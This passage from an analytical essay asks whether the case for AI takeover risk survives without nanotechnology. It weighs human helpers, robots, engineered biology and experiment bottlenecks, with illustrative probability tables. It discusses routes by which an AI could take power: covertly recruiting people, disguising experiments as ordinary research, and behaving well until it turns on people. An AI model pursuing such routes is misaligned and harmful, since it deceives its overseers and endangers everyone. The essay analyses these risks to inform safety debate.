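The evidence that nanotechnology drove people away is anecdotal. It comes from a few named critics and from forum members describing their own conversations, and nobody seems to have tested different versions of the argument on comparable audiences. Torres might have rejected AI risk whatever example Yudkowsky used. The anecdotes are consistent, though, and several come from people who wanted the argument to succeed.

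Quietly replacing nanotechnology with robots to make a scenario sound more reasonable also changes how much warning people could expect and which safeguards would help. In the comments on bhauth's post, one commenter thought that Christiano's scenarios put off fewer readers than Yudkowsky's. Another replied that the measures that would prevent a sudden takeover hardly overlap with those that would prevent a gradual loss of control. This commenter called the claim that an AI could quickly make its own computing hardware, without existing supply chains, "kind of central" to the sudden version, and said it was the claim for which people wanted evidence.

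### Why nanotechnology receded

None of these texts cites Smalley as a reason for leaving nanotechnology out. His influence could only have been indirect. He helped make the idea disreputable, which made it easier for critics to mock in 2023. However, the reactions to "diamondoid bacteria" seem to come from the strangeness of the phrase and the lack of experiments, and someone who had never heard of Smalley could have reacted the same way.

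Stalled research is a better-supported explanation, since Yudkowsky connected his change of wording to the lack of known ways to build diamond. But he changed only the word. Philip Moriarty told titotal that the world was "a long, long, loooong way" from the scenario, and Yudkowsky could have agreed with that about human scientists without changing his beliefs about a superintelligence.

Forum readers kept offering Yudkowsky persuasion as the reason. In the supplement, he and Soares explain the choice differently. They say a superintelligence doesn't need an overwhelming technological advantage to win, so they saw no need to spend much of the book on one. They may also have wanted to avoid the kind of reaction the earlier phrase had provoked, but they don't say so.

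Carlsmith comes closest to explaining the change through progress in AI. He says in his report that he focuses less than some others on very rapid jumps in ability, self-improving AIs, and one actor dominating the world, and that he takes account of objections and new framings of the problem that emerged once machine learning had become a prominent approach to AI. A capable AI that arrived as a commercial product and was copied by the million would already have access to money, machines and people, so it would have less need of a sudden technical breakthrough than an AI that started out isolated in one laboratory.

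AlphaFold made the protein step of Yudkowsky's plan more believable, and he used it to argue for that step. It also made it more believable that an AI could design a disease, which the book's takeover depends on. None of the writers covered here says that advances in biology were the reason for choosing diseases over assemblers.

The change is also smaller than the table suggests. Yudkowsky's institute had made its case for AI risk without nanotechnology in 2010, and Bostrom listed other routes to power in 2014. Christiano, Carlsmith and Karnofsky had no nanotechnology argument to give up, so part of the apparent change of mind comes from different people writing. Kokotajlo is one of the few who wrote about both nanotechnology and an alternative to it. Two years after giving superintelligences even odds of building a nanofactory, he published a scenario in which they had robots instead, which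 didn't require him to lower his estimate.

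## Whether the AI risk argument holds without nanotechnology

If Smalley was right, though mostly for the wrong reasons, no intelligence, however great, could build a molecular assembler or a nanofactory. The plan Yudkowsky described in 2008 would then lose the tool that gave an AI speed, secrecy and independence from human labour. The work would have been easy to hide because its early stages would fit in a few test tubes and the finished machine on a desk. An AI could still take power if other means, alone or combined, gave it enough speed, secrecy and independence.

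| Means | Speed | Secrecy | Independence from human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanofactory with Drexler's figures | Copies itself within hours | High after the laboratory stage | Nearly complete |
| Human helpers | Start at once, but work at human pace | Falls as their number grows | None |
| Robots and automated industry | Years to build up, perhaps much faster later | Low, though people may build them willingly | Complete only when robots can do every essential job |
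| Engineered living cells | Copy themselves within hours, after a long design stage | Fairly high | Partial, since nobody has grown a useful computer from cells |

### People, robots and living cells

People are the only substitute that already exists in large numbers. They have hands, vehicles and keys to buildings, and an AI could recruit them online without telling them who was paying. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, discussed how many people an AI would need. Cotra guessed that tens of millions now keep the world's AI systems running, including those who mine the materials, make the chips and run the power stations. Lee did not dispute the figure.

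A large conspiracy would be hard to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows the plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. A group of 100 would stay hidden for the year about 90 per cent of the time, a group of 1,000 about 37 per cent, and a group of 10,000 almost never. An AI could reduce the risk by hiding the plan from its workers, since people who think they work for an ordinary company wouldn't know there was anything to expose.

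Cotra worried that if machines did nearly everything and an AI needed only a few thousand people, it might get by with a small group of defectors or coerced workers. Lee thought a few thousand was implausible because the jobs that are hard to automate are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be at that mine. But he agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, and he hoped people would refuse.

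Sufficiently capable robots would end the need for those people, but current robots fall far short of that. Cotra estimated that about 10,000 humanoid robots are made a year and agreed that they are not very useful yet. Machines such as combine harvesters greatly increase output but still need people to run them. In 2026 Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100 per cent.

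If output started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, factories would have made about 20 million robots by the end of the eleventh year, roughly the size of the workforce Cotra guessed. If it doubled every three months, they would reach that total in a little over three years. Lee doubted that such a trend would start soon. Robot hands are still much worse than human ones, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is not worth buying. If robots lasted only a week, factories would have to make 520 million a year to keep 10 million at work. Six years earlier, Lee had seen pavement delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. They still had not, though he knew of no technical breakthrough they still needed.

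Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know one machine's quirks. Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could work out the rest by reading and by trial and error. Her second answer assumes that an AI can learn from fewer attempts than people need, which is also the main point in dispute about nanotechnology.

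Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Lee gives this less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Cotra's forecast depends only partly on robots, because she also allows for a superintelligence that directs people and robots to develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. She finds it hard to argue that the chance of this is very low.

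Once robots can build robots, growth could be fast. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that the system could double within weeks. That is hundreds of times slower than a nanofactory, but at one doubling every four weeks, capacity would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. The design assumes plentiful robot labour, which is the part that does not exist.

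To keep running without people, an AI would only have to replace its equipment faster than the equipment wore out, which would not require an economy as large as the human one. Solar panels and chips can last for many years. The dangerous period for the AI would be the first few weeks, because power grids soon fail without operators, and an AI without its own power supply would shut down when they did.

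Engineered biology, such as the redesigned algae that Yudkowsky preferred to pandemics as an example, comes closest to the nanofactory's ability to copy itself. Brains show that cells can compute, but nobody knows how to design cells that would grow into hardware an AI could run on. Biologists struggle with much simpler predictions. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* gives the example of moving one gene from a small plant into the bacterium *E. coli*. Nobody really knows whether the bacterium will make a working protein until they try it.

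### When one route closes

If several routes to power are independent, the chance that at least one works is one minus the product of their chances of failing:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is the chance that a route would work for an AI trying to take power.

| Chances of the other three routes | Total with nanotechnology at 0.5 | Total with nanotechnology at 0.05 |
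|---|---|---|
| People 0.5, robots 0.3, biology 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 each | 0.64 | 0.31 |

Nearly ruling out nanotechnology lowers the total probability that an AI could win by only a tenth if the alternatives, such as robots, persuasion or biology, are fairly promising, but halves it if they are poor. Smalley's dispute with Drexler therefore matters most to people who already doubt that an AI could win by those other means.

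In practice, an AI's routes to power are not independent. All of them require an AI that wants power and can plan well, and people who caught it trying one would start guarding the others. Some routes also depend on others. For example, an AI that planned to use robots would need people to build the first factories. Most importantly, slow experiments would delay every route that involves new technology.

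In a second invented example, the physical world is equally likely to be easy, meaning that intelligence can replace most experiments, or hard, meaning that it can't. Each route has the same average chance as before.

| Route | Easy world | Hard world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Robots | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Biology | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
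| At least one works | 0.997 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The total drops from 0.90 to 0.71 because the routes tend to fail together. The reason for giving up on nanotechnology now matters a great deal. If chemists found a barrier peculiar to assemblers, as Smalley thought he had, the other routes would keep their chances and the total would fall only to 0.66. If people instead learned that experiments take years however clever the experimenter, they would know they were in the hard world, and the total would fall to 0.42 even with nanotechnology still included. Doubts about how much trial and error the work needs, like those of Jones and titotal, therefore threaten the AI risk argument more than Smalley's "fingers" objections do.

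### How many experiments an AI would need

Cotra agreed with an interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that much of the wider disagreement about AI comes from different views of how much AI will speed up science and manufacturing. The argument over nanotechnology has centred on whether an AI could design a self-replicating machine that works the first time.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a forum post, argues that an AI could not build working nanobots on its first attempt. It leaves aside whether such machines are possible. The author argues that an engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every part on it, but nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for nanomachines. An AI could not calculate how the parts would behave, since the equations are too hard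 to solve for large systems. Nor could it hide its tests inside unrelated research, which would not produce the right data. It would need skilled people in good laboratories to build prototypes and report in detail how the prototypes failed. The author thinks that developers who wanted to delay this stage could do so by years, with a little cooperation from the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky replied, as he did in *AGI Ruin*, that people had once doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and added that he had considered folding the hardest step in his plan. His reply is a fair warning against confident claims that something can't be computed, but AlphaFold had decades of measurements to learn from. Nobody has comparable data for reactive tools and stiff molecular parts.

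Another participant quoted Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*, where he points out that engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. A good design can leave enough margin to work despite its designer's ignorance. But in the same passage, Drexler says that engineers still find the strength of a particular steel by pulling a sample until it breaks, or by looking it up in a table, which was itself compiled from such tests.

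Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some waiting is unavoidable. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, not 18, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The piece applies the same calculation to a hypothetical project that would take people 20 years, done by an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast.

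| Share of the 20 years spent waiting for experiments | Faster thinking only | Waiting also cut tenfold | Waiting also cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 11 weeks | 8 days |
| 50% | 10 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 90% | 18 years | 1.8 years | 9 weeks |

Faster thinking alone cannot shorten the project to less than two years. To finish in about a week, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, the AI would also have to remove 99 per cent of the waiting in a project that involved little waiting to begin with.

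Yudkowsky and Soares list ways an AI could avoid waiting on slow experiments. It could find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a faster one, run many rough tests at once, or combine several tests and work out the separate results by reasoning. It could also build equipment that tests things faster than people can, or design a device that works whichever of its guesses is right. They point out that the Human Genome Project, planned for fifteen years, finished two years early, and that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. They also note that programmers test constantly because testing is easy for them, while space probe designers, who can't, take great care to get things right before launch.

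These methods can save time, and together they could plausibly cut the waiting tenfold. The case for a hundredfold cut is weaker. The genome researchers sped up late in the project, after many years of building better tools. Probe designers work with materials and electronics that other people have tested thoroughly on Earth, an advantage that the forum post says nanomachine designers lack.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who takes the risk seriously, thinks an AI can get furthest by thought alone where people already have very accurate theories, but will need experiments where the answer depends on accidents of history (*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, 2023). For example, no theory could reveal that human cells use DNA, because evolution might have settled on something else.

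Drexler's stiff machines in a vacuum look like good candidates for design by reasoning alone, since they depend on well-understood physics and not on evolutionary history, but the calculations would require a lot of computing. Nielsen notes that, as far as he knows, physicists still can't derive the ordinary equations of flowing water from the quantum equation that governs its molecules. The protein route is less suited to reasoning alone because it starts inside living cells, whose workings depend on many accidents of evolution. It may therefore need the most testing, even though it needs the least new laboratory equipment. Tests on bacteria are cheap, however, and a laboratory can run thousands at once.

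Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* claims that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how material objects behave in the real world. This is too strong, because engineers already simulate many objects well enough to skip some physical tests, and developers have trained some robots entirely in simulation.

An AI might need many experiments and still run them without anyone realising. The post *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* summarises the hopeful view, which it disagrees with, that an AI would have to experiment at length before it could build nanofactories, giving people "many opportunities to notice what it's doing and stop it". But people would have to be looking to notice. The company in Ottawa worked for years before it published any experiments, although its patent applications gave some clues. An AI could also do much of the work openly, as medical or materials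 research that people were glad to pay for.

Epoch AI argues that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It could think of only one public study, Binder's, that started from explicit assumptions about AI workers and calculated what they could build. It suggests asking, for instance, whether a billion AIs as good as the top human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years. If they could, much smarter AIs surely could too. If not, people could at least argue about which extra abilities would make the difference.

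### What a slower route changes

If an AI needed several years of robot-building or laboratory work to become independent, people would have more warning. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of robots and the share of work that machines do at chipmakers such as TSMC. Lee would watch cost and ease of repair. He expects robots bolted to factory floors to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest, so he would take a rapid rise in general-purpose humanoid robots as the sign that he was wrong.

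The AI would also need people for longer, which would give it reasons to cooperate. According to the forum post, this is good news because an AI that can't replace people can work for them safely for a time while researchers study it, correct it and improve the next version. But good behaviour in that period would be weak evidence of good intentions, since an AI planning to turn on people later would behave well too.

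People would see at least some of an AI's abilities. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), argues that developers keep training AI systems to do impressive things, and that this training weeds out systems that hide what they can do. He argues that by the time an AI could develop nanotechnology, other AIs would already have done something slightly less impressive. This training would expose hidden skills more reliably than hidden goals.

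More time would give people more chances to switch off a dangerous system or restrict its access to laboratories. It would also remove one of the reasons to give an AI physical power. The forum post warns that developers who believed they needed nanomachines for a "pivotal act" might give an untested AI whatever equipment it asked for.

Extra time helps only if people use it, and Christiano doubts they would. He thinks there may be no clear alarm and that governments could respond badly even if everyone agreed on the danger. Meanwhile, people would depend on AI for more of their work, so switching it off would be more disruptive each year. Better robots would also shorten the delay, as the forum post concedes, because they could run a laboratory without people.

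### Taking control and taking it suddenly

Writers on both sides often run together three claims that depend on nanotechnology to very different degrees.

| Claim | What it requires | Effect of removing nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take lasting control | Enough people, institutions and machines that follow its directions | Small, if people or robots are a good route |
| AI could survive after killing everyone | Industry that runs without any human labour | Probably a later date |
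| AI could go from a computer to control of the world in days or weeks, with no build-up that people could see | A fast, hidden way to act on matter | Large |

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says she thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on people for important physical work, as human rulers have always relied on other people's labour. She agrees with Yudkowsky, however, that AI systems would need industry that runs without people before they could kill everyone.

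A sudden gain in intelligence need not bring a sudden physical takeover. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes describes the "foom" scenario that was common a decade or two ago, in which a small team's program goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using little computing power. Such a program could still spend years getting hold of factories. To take over as quickly as it became superintelligent, it would need something like nanotechnology, or a world where people had already put AI in charge of most machines.

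Christiano thinks that before any AI could overpower people with nanotechnology, other systems would either "kill humans in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. He still sees a good chance of an abrupt coup that leaves people little opportunity to resist, but it would follow a visible build-up in which people had handed over much of the work themselves. He expects the build-up to be short, with less than a year between a world where AI only does research and one with "killer robots everywhere".
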